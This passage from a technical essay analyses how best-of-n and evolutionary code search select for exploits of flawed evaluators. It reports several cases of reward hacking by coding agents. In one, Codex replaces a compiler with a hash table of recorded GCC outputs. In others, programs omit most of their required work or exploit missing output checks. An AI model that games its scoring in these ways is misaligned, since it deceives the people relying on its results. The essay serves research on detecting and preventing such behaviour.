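Kwa and colleagues then examined scores from two reward models, which are language models trained to predict what people prefer. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, though one test was ambiguous. This is somewhat reassuring for loops that use a trained judge, but they think real errors probably depend on quality, in which case the favourable theorem does not apply.

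Evaluators that run programs may well be worse in this respect. A single bug can give the worst possible candidate a perfect score, as the number overflow did in Feldt's aircraft-brake experiment, and a program that redefines the length of a list can get any score. If such an exploit were unrelated to the rest of the candidate's quality, a winner chosen for it would be no better than an ordinary sample. But many exploits replace the real work, as returning an empty list did in GenProg, which makes the winner worse than an ordinary sample.

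### Curves that rise and then fall

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of this decline. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they let a large "gold" reward model stand in for people. They used its preferences to train smaller proxy models, ran best-of-n against the proxies, and measured what happened to the gold score. It rose and then fell, following the curve

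R(d) = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β depend on the proxy. They chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000 and then found that it also predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

According to this curve, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and disappears at twice that distance. Doubling d means quadrupling the divergence, which takes a very large increase in n because the divergence grows only with log n. If the peak came at n = 19, for example, the gain would not disappear until about n = 8,100. So with the evaluators in that study, the best n was far below any harmful n. But the curve does not apply to every evaluator. Under Wahi's proxy A, the result at n = 100 is already worse than an ordinary sample.

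Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores. A larger proposer changed overoptimisation surprisingly little. Models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Both are small GPT-3-era models, so this is weak evidence about current ones, but it fits the view that the evaluator's flaws matter at least as much as the proposer's strength.

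In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found that the gain achievable by optimising against a proxy grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the divergence the search may use. Once K passes about log M, more optimisation brings little benefit and risks overoptimisation. For best-of-n, K is about log n, so the useful number of samples can grow as some power of M, but the gain grows only as √(log M). The formula closely fitted their tests with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. It applies to trained judges, but collecting more comparisons won't fix a bug in a hand-written evaluator, which stays until someone finds it.

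Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, did not assume any particular distribution of errors. They bounded the regret, which is how far the expected true reward of best-of-n falls short of that of some better way of answering. Up to a constant factor, the regret is at most

R·C·log(R/ε)/n + √(n·ε²).

Here R is the highest possible reward, and ε² is the evaluator's average squared error over the model's ordinary samples. C, the coverage, measures how well those samples cover the better answers. If the better method always gives a correct answer and the model gives one in 1% of its samples, C is 100. The first term shrinks as n grows because the samples are more likely to include a good answer. The second term grows because the search has more chances to find an answer that the evaluator overrates.

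These are worst-case results, and a particular evaluator may do much better. But Huang and colleagues also prove that in some cases the loss does grow as √(n·ε²). Even with the best choice of n, best-of-n can have a regret of about ε^(2/3), while the best possible method achieves about ε. Ignoring constants, an ε of 0.01 would mean a regret of 0.046 instead of 0.01.

A low average error can also be misleading. In Wahi's example, ε² is 0.016 for proxy A and 0.405 for proxy B, and with eight samples A is much the better choice. But with 1,000 samples A too returns a nearly worthless output, because its worst error is on an output too rare to add much to the average.

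Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that, as n grows, the expected true reward either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. It can therefore keep rising, rise and then fall, keep falling, or fall and then rise.

The theorem is too strong as stated. It needs a further condition, such as that the true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises. Suppose a model has four outputs, ordered from lowest to highest proxy score, with probabilities of 90%, 9%, 0.9% and 0.1% and true rewards of 0, 1, 0 and 1. The expected true reward rises from 0.09 with one sample to 0.73 with 25, falls to 0.30 with 250, then rises again to 0.99 with 5,000.

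An evaluator with several unrelated bugs could easily produce a pattern like this. A user who saw the true reward fall or rise could not be sure that the trend would continue.

### Softer selection

If always taking the top score causes the problem, one response is to choose less greedily. The simplest way is to use a smaller n, but this requires some idea of the n at which true quality peaks, which the proxy score does not show.

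Soft best-of-n draws n samples and picks one at random, with probability proportional to e^(λ·score). If λ is zero, every sample has the same chance, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. For a fixed λ, the output distribution converges as n grows instead of moving ever further towards the top score.

Wahi calculates that distribution for the five outputs under proxy A. At the best λ, the expected true reward is about 0.67, almost the same as the 0.68 from ordinary best-of-8. At λ = 20, it falls to 0.40. In this example, softening does no better than choosing n well. It makes extra samples safer, but the user has to choose λ.

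HedgeTune, a procedure from Khalaf and colleagues, finds a good value of λ or n. It can also tune Best-of-Poisson, a variant that draws the number of samples at random and closely approximates the ideal softened distribution with a single setting. HedgeTune needs a calibration set of outputs with both proxy scores and true rewards, and it looks for the point where optimizing harder stops increasing the true reward. Users could get the true rewards from people or from a judge too expensive to run on every sample. The procedure relies on the true reward having a single peak, so several unrelated bugs could lead it to a poor setting. It also can't account for an exploit that is missing from the calibration set.

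In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 responses to a single prompt and built an evaluator that scored them correctly, except that it reversed the order of the highest-scoring ones. Even when the errors affected only the top 5%, well-tuned soft selection got about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from around n = 50. In another experiment, they trained small proxies on the preferences of a gold model, some of them with a quarter of the labels wrong. When true reward declined under best-of-n, tuning avoided the decline. When a proxy disagreed with the gold model throughout, the best λ was zero, which means ignoring the proxy, because softening the selection can't extract good answers from such an evaluator.

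### Pessimism and caution

Huang and colleagues propose a different rule, InferenceTimePessimism, which limits the effect of a single very large overestimate in the scores. It uses the samples to set a cut-off score, rejects every candidate below it, and accepts each candidate above it with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the cut-off. A candidate twice as far above the cut-off as another is therefore twice as likely to be accepted, while under the exponential rule of soft best-of-n it could be hundreds of times as likely.

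This method can provably match the best possible regret up to a constant factor, and its guarantee does not get worse as n grows. The proof assumes that rewards have an upper limit and that the evaluator's average squared error is small. The user also has to set a parameter that controls how high the cut-off is. The ideal value depends on the coverage and the error, which are usually unknown.

The method does well on Wahi's five outputs if the cut-off is well chosen. With a cut-off of 0.45 under proxy A and many samples, it returns c about 74% of the time and e about 4% of the time, for an expected true reward of 0.76. That is higher than the peak of ordinary best-of-n, but finding this cut-off required knowing the true rewards.

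The results on real models are more modest. Huang and colleagues compared ordinary best-of-n with pessimism at n = 8,192, using the small model Phi-3-Mini and four reward models. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, best-of-n with the weakest reward model was 5.6% less accurate than a single sample, while pessimism was 0.9% more accurate. With the strongest reward model, best-of-n improved accuracy by 13.1% and pessimism by 12.4%. Many of the differences were not statistically significant. Huang and colleagues suspect this is because the answers were simply right or wrong, a case where their theory predicts that best-of-n will do nearly as well as possible. Pessimism seems most valuable when the evaluator is poor and the user doesn't know what n to choose.

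In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) consider that method too conservative because it holds back all unusual answers, whether or not the evaluator is wrong about them. Their alternative, "caution", lowers the scores of individual answers. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity on ordinary answers. The network should predict well for familiar answers and badly for strange ones, so they subtract a multiple of its prediction error from each answer's score and choose the answer with the highest result.

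They tested caution with a Llama model of 3 billion parameters, training the small network on GSM8K only. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at n = 512:

| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with caution | Caution alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

Caution helped on all three tests, including two it was not trained for. But as the last column shows, the best policy on the two harder tests was to ignore the reward model and return the most familiar-looking answer. On BigBench-Hard, the reward model had become so misleading that using even a heavily corrected version of it made the results worse.

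In an example from Yu and colleagues, the reward model gave its top score among 1,000 answers to a long, wrong one that ignored the required format, while caution selected a short, correct one in the usual format. Part of caution's gain may therefore come from favouring answers in the expected form. The proof that caution beats ordinary best-of-n covers only a simplified setting with linear rewards and rather strong assumptions. A network that predicted the reward model's activity more accurately sometimes worked less well, because it also became good at predicting that activity on strange answers.

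It is not clear how well caution would work on programs. It should help against bizarre-looking exploits, such as a program that redefines its own lists, but it would do little against an ordinary-looking program that happens to exploit a bug, because the network would detect nothing unusual in it.

### Quantilizers and what they give up

A quantilizer offers a simpler guarantee. It ranks outputs by proxy score, takes the top fraction q of the ordinary distribution, and picks at random from that fraction according to the outputs' ordinary probabilities. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it as a safer alternative to maximisation for cases where the stated goal leaves out things that people care about. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a system told to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash.

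A quantilizer can't make any output more than 1/q times as likely as in an ordinary sample. If the model writes an exploit 0.8% of the time and q is 10%, the quantilizer returns the exploit at most 8% of the time, however many samples it draws. Best-of-500 could return it 98% of the time. A well-behaved model's low rate of exploits therefore continues to give protection as the quantilizer draws more samples, unlike in a search that always takes the top score.

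Quantilization samples at random from the top-scoring fraction q of options. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of agents, compares this to picking a random apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. It also objects that someone has to supply a distribution that is safe to sample from, estimate how harmful its errors are, and decide how much risk to take. Lowering q will seem to improve performance while increasing the risk, and the failure may come suddenly.

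Wahi's five outputs show how this could happen. Under proxy A, the top 20% of ordinary samples contains only c, d and e, and picking from it at random gives an expected true reward of 0.79, the best result of any method here. Narrowing the pool raises the proxy score but lowers the expected true reward, to 0.69 for the top 10%, 0.36 for the top 4% (which contains only d and e) and 0.10 for the top 0.5%. A quantilizer protects only against flaws that are rare in ordinary samples. Under proxy B, the top half is all the worthless output a, so any q up to 50% gives a true reward of zero.

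The main drawback is that the limit also applies to good outputs. With q at 10%, a brilliant program that the model writes once in a million samples can be returned at most once in 100,000 runs. That may be acceptable when the user wants a reliable answer to an ordinary question, but it would defeat the purpose of FunSearch, which drew so many samples because such programs are rare. Pessimism also limits how much likelier any one output can become, and caution lowers the scores of unusual answers, so both will probably make a search miss some discoveries. A search for new algorithms has to be able to select rare programs, so it depends on the evaluator to distinguish discoveries from exploits.

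## Evolutionary search: how inheritance compounds small departures

Best-of-n draws all n samples from the same prompt, so it can make a behaviour at most n times as likely as in an ordinary sample. In an evolutionary loop, the winner of one round goes into the prompt for the next, so this limit applies to each round separately. Over many rounds, small departures from what the model would normally write can add up to a program it would almost never write in one attempt.

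### An exploit that takes three edits

Suppose an exploit takes three edits to a program, each building on the one before, and the model makes each edit in one sample out of a hundred. The probability that a single sample contains all three is 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100, so the exploit appears on average about once in a million independent samples.

If the loop keeps each partial step and uses it as the next parent, the model needs about 100 samples for each of the three edits, or about 300 in all. Three rounds of best-of-100 would produce the whole exploit about 25% of the time, provided that each partial step wins its round, compared with about 0.03% of the time for a single best-of-300.

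How much inheritance helps depends on whether the partial steps survive. A first edit that raises the score a little survives in almost any loop, but a loop that keeps only the top program discards an edit that lowers the score. If the first two edits raise the score only when combined, the model has to make both in one sample, which takes about 10,000 samples and brings the total to about 10,100.

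Edits that leave the score unchanged are an intermediate case. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) describes a loop that lets a child replace its parent when their scores tie, to promote diversity. AlphaEvolve's database also keeps lower-scoring programs if they fill a different niche. In Farahbakhsh and colleagues' load-balancing task, printing the inputs presumably did not raise the score by itself, but it let later candidates hardcode the answers.

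The same arithmetic applies to legitimate improvements and is the main reason to use evolution. But it makes a low base rate less reassuring. A developer who tests the model on the starting prompt may correctly find that it writes the exploit once in a million samples, but the rate rises to one in a hundred once the parent contains two of the three edits.

### How far a lineage can move

A similar argument bounds how far selection can shift a whole lineage. Take a scheme in which the model writes n children of the current program, and the highest-scoring child becomes the next parent. Let x₀ be the starting program and xₜ the program that the loop keeps in generation t. If the model wrote only one child per generation, with no selection, a particular lineage would have the probability

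P(x₁, …, x_T) = π(x₁ | x₀) · π(x₂ | x₁) · … · π(x_T | x_{T−1}).

With selection, each factor π becomes πₙ, the best-of-n distribution for that parent. Call the new product Q. The logarithm of Q/P is a sum with one term per generation, and averaging it over the lineages that the search keeps gives the chain rule for KL divergence:

KL(Q ‖ P) = Σₜ E[KL(πₙ(· | xₜ₋₁) ‖ π(· | xₜ₋₁))].

Each term is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, the bound for a single best-of-n choice, so

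KL(Q ‖ P) ≤ T(log n − (n − 1)/n).

For 100 generations of 10 children, this comes to 100 × (2.303 − 0.9), or about 140 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A single best-of-1,000 draws the same number of samples, but its divergence can't exceed 5.9 nats. A divergence of 140 nats means that the lineages the search keeps are, on geometric average, about 10⁶¹ times as likely as they would be without selection.

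Beirami and colleagues prove a parallel result for a method that selects while a model is still writing. The method samples n versions of the next block of text, keeps the highest-scoring one and continues from there. The bound on the divergence grows in proportion to the number of blocks, for the same reason. They add that this method generally reaches a similar trade-off between reward and divergence with an n ten times smaller.

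In practice, the divergence of a lineage is probably well below the bound. When a model repeats itself, as in the mutation chains of Gurkan and colleagues, the candidates differ little, so each generation adds much less divergence than it could. Many lineages can also end in the same program, so the divergence of the last program, which is mostly what users care about, may be far smaller than that of the lineage. And many loops keep a parent until a child beats it, so a hundred rounds may produce only a handful of steps, although each step reflects a choice among more children.

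Divergence also measures how much room the search has to move, not how much harm it does. Even the legitimate results of a long search lie far from anything the model would write unaided. Wahi gives an example with three equally likely outputs, all worthless, where the evaluator wrongly gives the second a score of 1 and the others 0. One method returns the first output 70% of the time and each of the others 15%. It has a divergence of 0.28, yet it returns the overrated output less often than the model does. Another method returns the overrated output 40% of the time instead of 33%, so it exploits the evaluator more, though its divergence is only 0.013.

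So the derivation shows that a limit has gone, and we need experiments to tell how searches use the freedom.

### What happens to a high scorer's descendants

The case studies in *Where Autonomy Belongs* (2026) show lineages working as intended. On Cloudcast, a task of planning cheap data transfers between cloud servers, the best of four initial programs scored 0.00132 and the best descendant scored 0.00162, 22% higher. The search took into account how well each initial program's descendants were doing, so it divided its effort among the four unequally, in the ratio 8:16:18:3. The paper treats the gains as evidence that refinement beats one-shot generation, but comparing four first attempts with a whole search can't show that.

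A search that favours successful lineages also favours any exploit with a high score. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* uses settings from the open-source system OpenEvolve. Each island holds at most five programs, and the search draws 70% of its parents from the top fifth. On a full island, the top fifth is a single program, so if an exploit has the highest score, it gets about 70% of the children. After every 50 new programs, the search also copies the best programs to neighbouring islands.

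In that study's circle-packing runs with GPT-5.2-Codex and no exploit detector, the highest scores exceeded ten billion. The true record is about 2.636, so no legitimate program could have displaced the exploits. The same runs still produced legitimate packings that scored 2.63599, equal to the best result with a detector. Either the exploits arrived late or the remaining 30% of parents were enough to sustain the search for legitimate packings. Each setting had only two runs, so this may not be typical.

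A search can lose good work, though. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* describes a run in which the best program at iteration 1,073 was genuine and of a promising new type. The search later discarded it and, at iteration 1,264, produced a program that exploited the scoring. The researchers reported the earlier program as their result. They caution that a single run can't distinguish a reliable discovery from a lucky lineage.

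### Search length on KernelBench and ALE-Bench

Bingchen Zhao and three colleagues at Weco AI, which works on code-optimising agents, measured what happens as a search gets longer. They used two benchmarks in *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a paper for a workshop on recursive self-improvement at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference. On each benchmark, the agent could see only a public score, and the researchers kept a private score to check whether the improvements were real.

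In the 43 tasks from KernelBench, the goal was to speed up a GPU kernel, a small program that carries out one operation on a graphics processor. The public score was how much faster the kernel ran on its own. For the private score, the researchers put the kernel into a full model and measured how fast the model trained. In the 10 tasks from ALE-Bench, the goal was to write heuristics for problems such as scheduling and packing. The public score came from a limited set of test cases, and the private score came from the full hidden set.

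The researchers tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5, all released in late 2025. At each of 100 steps, the agent edited some code and ran the public evaluation, and a tree search chose which candidates to develop further. Each model made three attempts at every task. The researchers labelled a result as reward hacking if the public score improved on the original program but the private score did not. On KernelBench, a kernel that failed the private evaluation altogether also counted. The plain search gave these rates:

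| Model | KernelBench | ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% ± 0.8 | 43.3% ± 19.3 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 70.5% ± 4.1 | 55.7% ± 5.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0% ± 3.1 | 33.3% ± 13.1 |
| **Average** | 78.5% | 44.1% |

The model with the lowest rate on one benchmark had the highest on the other, although the ALE-Bench figures are very uncertain because they come from only ten tasks. The overall rates were 73.8% on KernelBench and 46.8% on ALE-Bench, including four variants that added self-critique, which had mixed results.

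On KernelBench, the researchers also compared the share of tasks with a better public score to the share with a better private score. The difference was 26.4 percentage points at step 10 and 57.8 at step 100. The abstract describes this as a rise in the percentage of reward hacking, but it isn't quite the same measure as in the table, because a task where only the private score improved would offset one where only the public score did.

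*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* attributes the rise in reward hacking to compounding. In its account, early steps capture most of the legitimate gains, while later steps increasingly favour programs that exploit the public score, and further steps build on those programs. This is plausible, but a search without inheritance could produce the same curve. The best public score found so far can't fall, so neither can the share of tasks with a public improvement. If honest gains are easier to find and come early, the gap between that share and the share of tasks with honest gains will widen even when every candidate is an independent sample.

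### SpecBench and longer programs

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test by the same four researchers. It has agents write whole systems in 30 tasks, which range from a JSON parser (about 1,500 lines in the reference version) to an operating-system kernel (about 110,000). The agent receives a written specification and a set of visible tests, which it can run any number of times. The researchers then run held-out tests that the agent never sees.

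Most visible tests check one feature at a time, while the held-out tests combine features. For a database, one visible test might check that the program can join two tables, and another that it can group rows. A held-out test might run a query that joins two tables, groups the result and filters the groups. The specification requires such combinations to work, and a reference program passes both sets of tests. Zhao and colleagues define the reward hacking gap as the visible pass rate minus the held-out pass rate.

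They ran three coding agents: Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenCode with several other models. An outer loop decided which program the agent should work on next, using one of three strategies:

- **AIDE** is a tree search. It picks the most promising program so far and asks for a fix or an improvement, and it can also start new drafts.
- **Linear** revises a single program again and again and returns the last version.
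- **Autoresearch** also follows a single chain, but keeps the version with the best visible score.

Nearly all combinations passed almost all the visible tests, but they differed greatly on the held-out ones. The gap between visible and held-out results tended to be larger for bigger systems. Its 90th percentile rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. Length explained only about a fifth of the variation, though.

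No search strategy was consistently safest. With Claude Code, all three strategies had gaps of 43 to 48 points. With Codex, AIDE had the best held-out score and Autoresearch had the largest gap. With OpenCode, AIDE had the largest gap. The researchers conclude that search strategy matters less than model capability, and stronger models had smaller gaps.

Longer search had a mixed effect. For AIDE and Linear, the typical gap (the average of the middle half of runs) grew in the later steps. For Autoresearch, it stayed fairly flat but above zero. The worst tenth of runs had large gaps throughout, and these often grew. With more steps, the agents had time both to fix real faults and to fit the visible tests more closely, and the balance varied by setting.

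Linear passes on whatever the agent wrote last, without comparing candidates. Its gap can still grow because the agent sees the visible tests and adds fixes for the ones that fail. Each version inherits the earlier fixes, so the program can pass more and more single-feature tests without acquiring a structure that makes the features work together, even if no step looks like cheating.

### The compiler that became a lookup table

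The clearest case of a search selecting an exploit over real work comes from a run on SpecBench's C compiler task in which AIDE directed Codex. The task has 46 visible tests and 299 held-out ones.

At one point in the search, Codex wrote a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines. It passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones, so its performance carried over fairly well to unseen programs.

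Later in the same run, Codex switched to running the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler installed on the machine, and recording their output. It then wrote a "compiler" built around a 2,900-line table. When this program receives source code, it computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the text, and looks it up in the table instead of compiling the code. If the hash is there, the program produces instructions that print the stored output.

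This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. AIDE selected it over the genuine compiler because that one passed only 53% of the visible tests.

Codex must have built the table knowingly, since nobody builds one like it by accident. The loop simply selected the useless program over a partly working compiler, based on the only evidence available. It would have made the same selection if Codex had written the table in just one of many attempts.

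Whether inheritance contributed anything is less clear. Zhao and colleagues describe the genuine compiler as an earlier program in the same run, but the lookup table need not have descended from it. The two programs have little in common, and a capable coding agent could write the table in a single session. Best-of-n would have selected the same program if both had been in its pool.

Such deliberate exploits were rare in SpecBench. The most common failure was one the researchers call feature isolation. On the SQL database task, agents often wrote separate code for selecting, joining, grouping and filtering, with no shared record of which columns existed. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because its grouping code couldn't find columns that a join had brought in. That task has only 11 held-out tests, so each counts for about nine percentage points. Zhao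 and colleagues say this is not deliberate reward hacking. An honest programmer in a hurry might produce the same code by fixing failing tests one at a time.

### What the gaps include

Both Weco studies therefore use "reward hacking" for a wide range of failures, and we can't tell from their headline rates how often a search found an exploit. Some of the KernelBench failures were exploits in the ordinary sense, such as edits that disable gradients, which a model needs to learn, or that work only for a narrow set of input sizes. But a kernel can also be faster without measurably speeding up a model that spends most of its time on other operations. If the true effect on training speed is zero, measurement noise will put the private result at or below the original speed about half the time, and the study's rule then counts the faster kernel as hacking.

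On ALE-Bench, a heuristic that fits the public test cases slightly too closely gets the same label. This is ordinary overfitting, in which the search selects for luck, as best-of-n does with a noisy evaluator.

In a useful check on SpecBench's measure, Zhao and colleagues tested a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision in a separate project. Its developers had tested it against a large public test suite, so nobody had fitted it to SpecBench's visible tests. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Nearly all of the gap came from invalid programs that a compiler should reject, such as one that defines the same variable twice. The public test suite had never checked whether the compiler rejected such programs.

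The researchers present this as evidence that reward hacking also occurs in human-guided development. It seems more natural to conclude that a gap of this size can arise without anyone gaming the visible tests, because the held-out tests cover more. Agents in AIDE runs had a median gap of 55 points on the same task, which is far too large for broader coverage alone to explain. The researchers also tried making the visible tests more like the held-out ones, which narrowed the gap on some tasks and widened it on others.

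Neither study included a group of independent samples with the same budget. All three SpecBench strategies refine earlier code, and so did every search in the KernelBench and ALE-Bench study. Without such a control, we can't separate the effect of inheritance from the effect of trying more candidates. The omission is common. *Lineage Is Memory* (2026) cites an audit of 27 systems that optimise code or settings for recommendation and ranking, which found that none had run a random or restarted search with an equal budget. *Lineage Is Memory* itself uses the sort of design needed to study inheritance. It varies separately whether candidates inherit from a parent and how much feedback the model sees, and it keeps the search data apart from the final test data.

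### Evolution against independent sampling

Several papers from 2026 do make the comparison for legitimate performance. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) gave each method a $20 budget for each of nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve, an open evolutionary system, on four of them. A second method prompted the model with earlier programs chosen at random from those that had run without errors, regardless of their scores. It matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six. This suggests that some of evolution's benefit comes from letting the model see earlier attempts, whether or not they were the best ones, but the evidence is thin because ShinkaEvolve was run only once per problem.

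Inheritance did better in the tests by Beck and colleagues. Their method, Hill Sampling, is a very simple form of evolution in which the model writes many edits of the best program so far and the loop keeps the winner. They compared it with repeated sampling, which always edits the original program, using the same number of model responses. On circle packing, only versions of Hill Sampling reached the top scores. On a problem about sums and differences of sets, there was no significant difference. On Erdős's minimum-overlap problem, Hill Sampling found the best result, although repeated sampling also did well on average. They had seen reward hacking on these tasks and added checks to the evaluators to prevent it, so the advantage probably doesn't come from reward hacking. Their best circle packing took only 14 rounds of 512 samples, so inheritance can help even over a few generations.

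Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, object that generating the same number of programs can take different numbers of tokens, the units of text by which companies charge for model use. An evolutionary prompt contains the parent program and part of the archive, and some systems make extra model calls to steer the search. With GPT-5 mini, each new program took between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens in evolutionary search, compared with 4,000 to 6,000 for an independent sample.

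The comparison uses 600 recorded runs from three evolutionary systems on five tasks, with 40 runs of 200 steps for each system on each task. The baseline is 8,000 independently sampled programs per task, and exploits are excluded from both sides. The table shows evolution's best score divided by the best score from independent sampling with the same number of tokens. Each range covers the three systems, and the last column repeats the test with another model.

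| Task | GPT-5 mini | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn triangle problem | 1.23–1.28 | 1.17–1.26 (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
| Circle packing | 1.01–1.04 | 1.01–1.07 (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
| Cloudcast | 0.99–1.05 | 1.53–1.59 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Transaction scheduling | 1.02–1.04 | 1.15–1.25 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| PRISM (scheduling requests to language models) | 1.00 | 1.06–1.15 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |

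With GPT-5 mini, evolution gained 5% or less in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and system. The exception was the Heilbronn problem, which asks for points in a triangle such that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. On that problem, editing a good program kept producing improvements for a long time. On the other tasks, a fresh attempt did almost as well as an edit.

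The results with Gemini suggest that this doesn't depend on the tasks alone. On Cloudcast, evolution improved on sampling by 0 to 5% with one model and by more than 50% with another. The comparison also somewhat favours sampling, because it ends at 8,000 samples, when sampling had nearly stopped improving on most tasks but the evolutionary runs were still getting better.

So inheritance adds anything from nothing to more than half of the score, depending on the task and the model. We should expect similar variation for exploits. Inheritance will hardly speed up the discovery of an exploit that the model can write in a single attempt, but it could greatly speed up the discovery of one that needs a series of small gains.

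### Whether inheritance found the exploits

One of the exploits that Oved and colleagues removed allows a direct but rough comparison between evolutionary search and independent sampling. The transaction-scheduling task asks for an order that processes 300 database transactions, in three groups of 100, as quickly as possible. The evaluator checked for duplicates but not for missing transactions. The best program from AdaEvolve, an evolutionary system, scheduled one transaction from each group and left out the other 297. It scored 406% higher than the best independent sample. When the researchers required complete schedules, AdaEvolve's advantage fell to 2%.

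Evolution found an exploit that 8,000 independent samples seem to have missed, but this is compatible with inheritance making no difference to the discovery. The best independent sample seems not to have used the exploit, since the correction left the score ratio unchanged for EvoX, a system whose winning programs were all complete. Only three of 120 evolutionary runs on the task ended with a winner that left out transactions. The 120 runs produced about 24,000 programs in total. If each program had the same small chance of starting such an exploit, with no help from inheritance, we would expect about one in 8,000 independent samples, and the chance of seeing none would be about 37%.

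Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) described the same exploit a month earlier in *Evolution or Illusion?*, a study of whether to use a budget for more runs or longer ones. It appeared in 2 of AdaEvolve's 40 runs. At that rate, one run would have a 5% chance of producing the exploit, and three runs about a 15% chance. Taking the best of many separate runs is best-of-n applied to whole lineages instead of single programs, and it brings out rare exploits in the same way.

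Leaving out most of the work also needs no chain of edits, because a model could write such a program in one attempt, as it could the compiler's lookup table. The three-edit calculation, in which inheritance cuts a million samples to 300, applies to exploits that do need a chain, and there is much less evidence of those. The best example is the load-balancing programs, where the second step used information that the first had exposed. The Heilbronn results show that long chains of small gains do occur in legitimate programs. However, that task's evaluator checks its input properly and the audit found no exploits there, so the results don't show whether a flawed evaluator would have led the search to an exploit through a similar series of gains.

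There is much stronger evidence for what inheritance does once an exploit has appeared. In the worst transaction-scheduling run, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all the candidates reached the same score. A user who spots a single exploit among 8,000 independent samples can discard it and take the second-best program, which is probably legitimate, but in this evolved population the next 68 programs use the same exploit. In three of the runs, the exploit had filled the whole top of the archive, and the researchers left those runs out of the corrected comparison.

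## Programs that score well on the wrong task

The schedule that left out 297 of 300 transactions broke no rule that its evaluator enforced. Some exploits interfere with the scoring code, but many, like this one, don't need to. A model that is honestly trying to do the task can write this kind of exploit without noticing.

### Weights that favour the wrong part of the problem

*MadEvolve* (Li, Zang and Münchmeyer, 2026) applied a system similar to AlphaEvolve to problems in cosmology. One task was to reconstruct how matter was distributed in the early universe from its distribution today. Sound waves in the early universe made clumps of matter slightly more likely to be a certain distance apart, and cosmologists use that distance as a ruler. Gravity has since blurred this pattern, and a good reconstruction sharpens it again.

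The researchers ran each candidate on a simulated universe whose initial distribution they knew, and computed the correlation r(k) between the reconstructed and true distributions. The wavenumber k is larger for smaller structures, and a perfect reconstruction has r(k) = 1 at every k. The original score averaged r(k) with equal weight for all scales. The search found algorithms that traded a lot of accuracy at large scales for slight gains at small ones. They scored well, but the ruler shows up mainly at large scales, and Li and colleagues call the algorithms scientifically useless.

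When every bin has equal weight, the average depends on how the range is divided. The final version of the metric uses 50 logarithmically spaced bins between k = 0.01 and k = 0.5, which puts about 29 of them below 0.1. Even spacing would put only about 9 there, so a candidate could lose 0.2 of correlation in each of those 9 bins, gain 0.05 in each of the other 41, and finish with a higher average.

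Li and colleagues solved the problem by penalizing programs whose correlation at large scales fell below a minimum. Giving the large scales more weight would have been a weaker remedy, because enough gains at small scales could still have outweighed a loss at large scales. With the penalty, the search still raised the average correlation from 0.752 to 0.924 when it started from the standard method, and from 0.933 to 0.959 when it started from the best method designed by people.

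Someone reading the code of a useless algorithm might well see nothing wrong, because the code would contain ordinary physics. A plot of r(k) would reveal the problem at once, but the loop selected candidates only by the average.

### Checks that nobody wrote

In Farahbakhsh and colleagues' audit, the original evaluator for the signal-cleaning task didn't check the length of the output. A candidate that returned only two samples scored 0.9259, while the exact clean signal scores 0.727. The metric rewards a signal that seldom changes direction and correlates with the clean one. Two samples form a single straight segment, which can't change direction, and the correlation between two pairs of numbers is always +1 or −1 unless one pair is constant.

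A search could reach this result without any attempt to game the score, through a series of sensible-looking edits that only lengthen the filter's window. Many smoothing filters average over a sliding window, and without padding at the ends, a longer window gives a shorter output. If the window is one sample shorter than the signal, the output has two samples.

A similar gap let the constant row score 0.994 on the table-ordering task, where the best honest answer scored 0.737. The score depends on how much of each row repeats the beginning of the row before it, so when all the rows are identical, every row after the first is a complete match.

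Searches don't always find such a gap. The four other systems in the comparison, each limited to at most 100 candidates, had published scores between 0.716 and 0.731 on the table task, so their winning programs evidently did not use a constant row. A model can produce an output of the wrong length through an ordinary bug, but it has to abandon the task to throw away the table. This weak evidence suggests that with an honest model, the most dangerous missing checks are those that would have caught common mistakes.

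Farahbakhsh and colleagues now check the output's shape, contents and completeness against the task's own data before they compute a score. These checks can't fix a flawed metric. The signal metric still gives oversmoothed signals higher scores, because the researchers left it unchanged to keep their scores comparable with earlier work.

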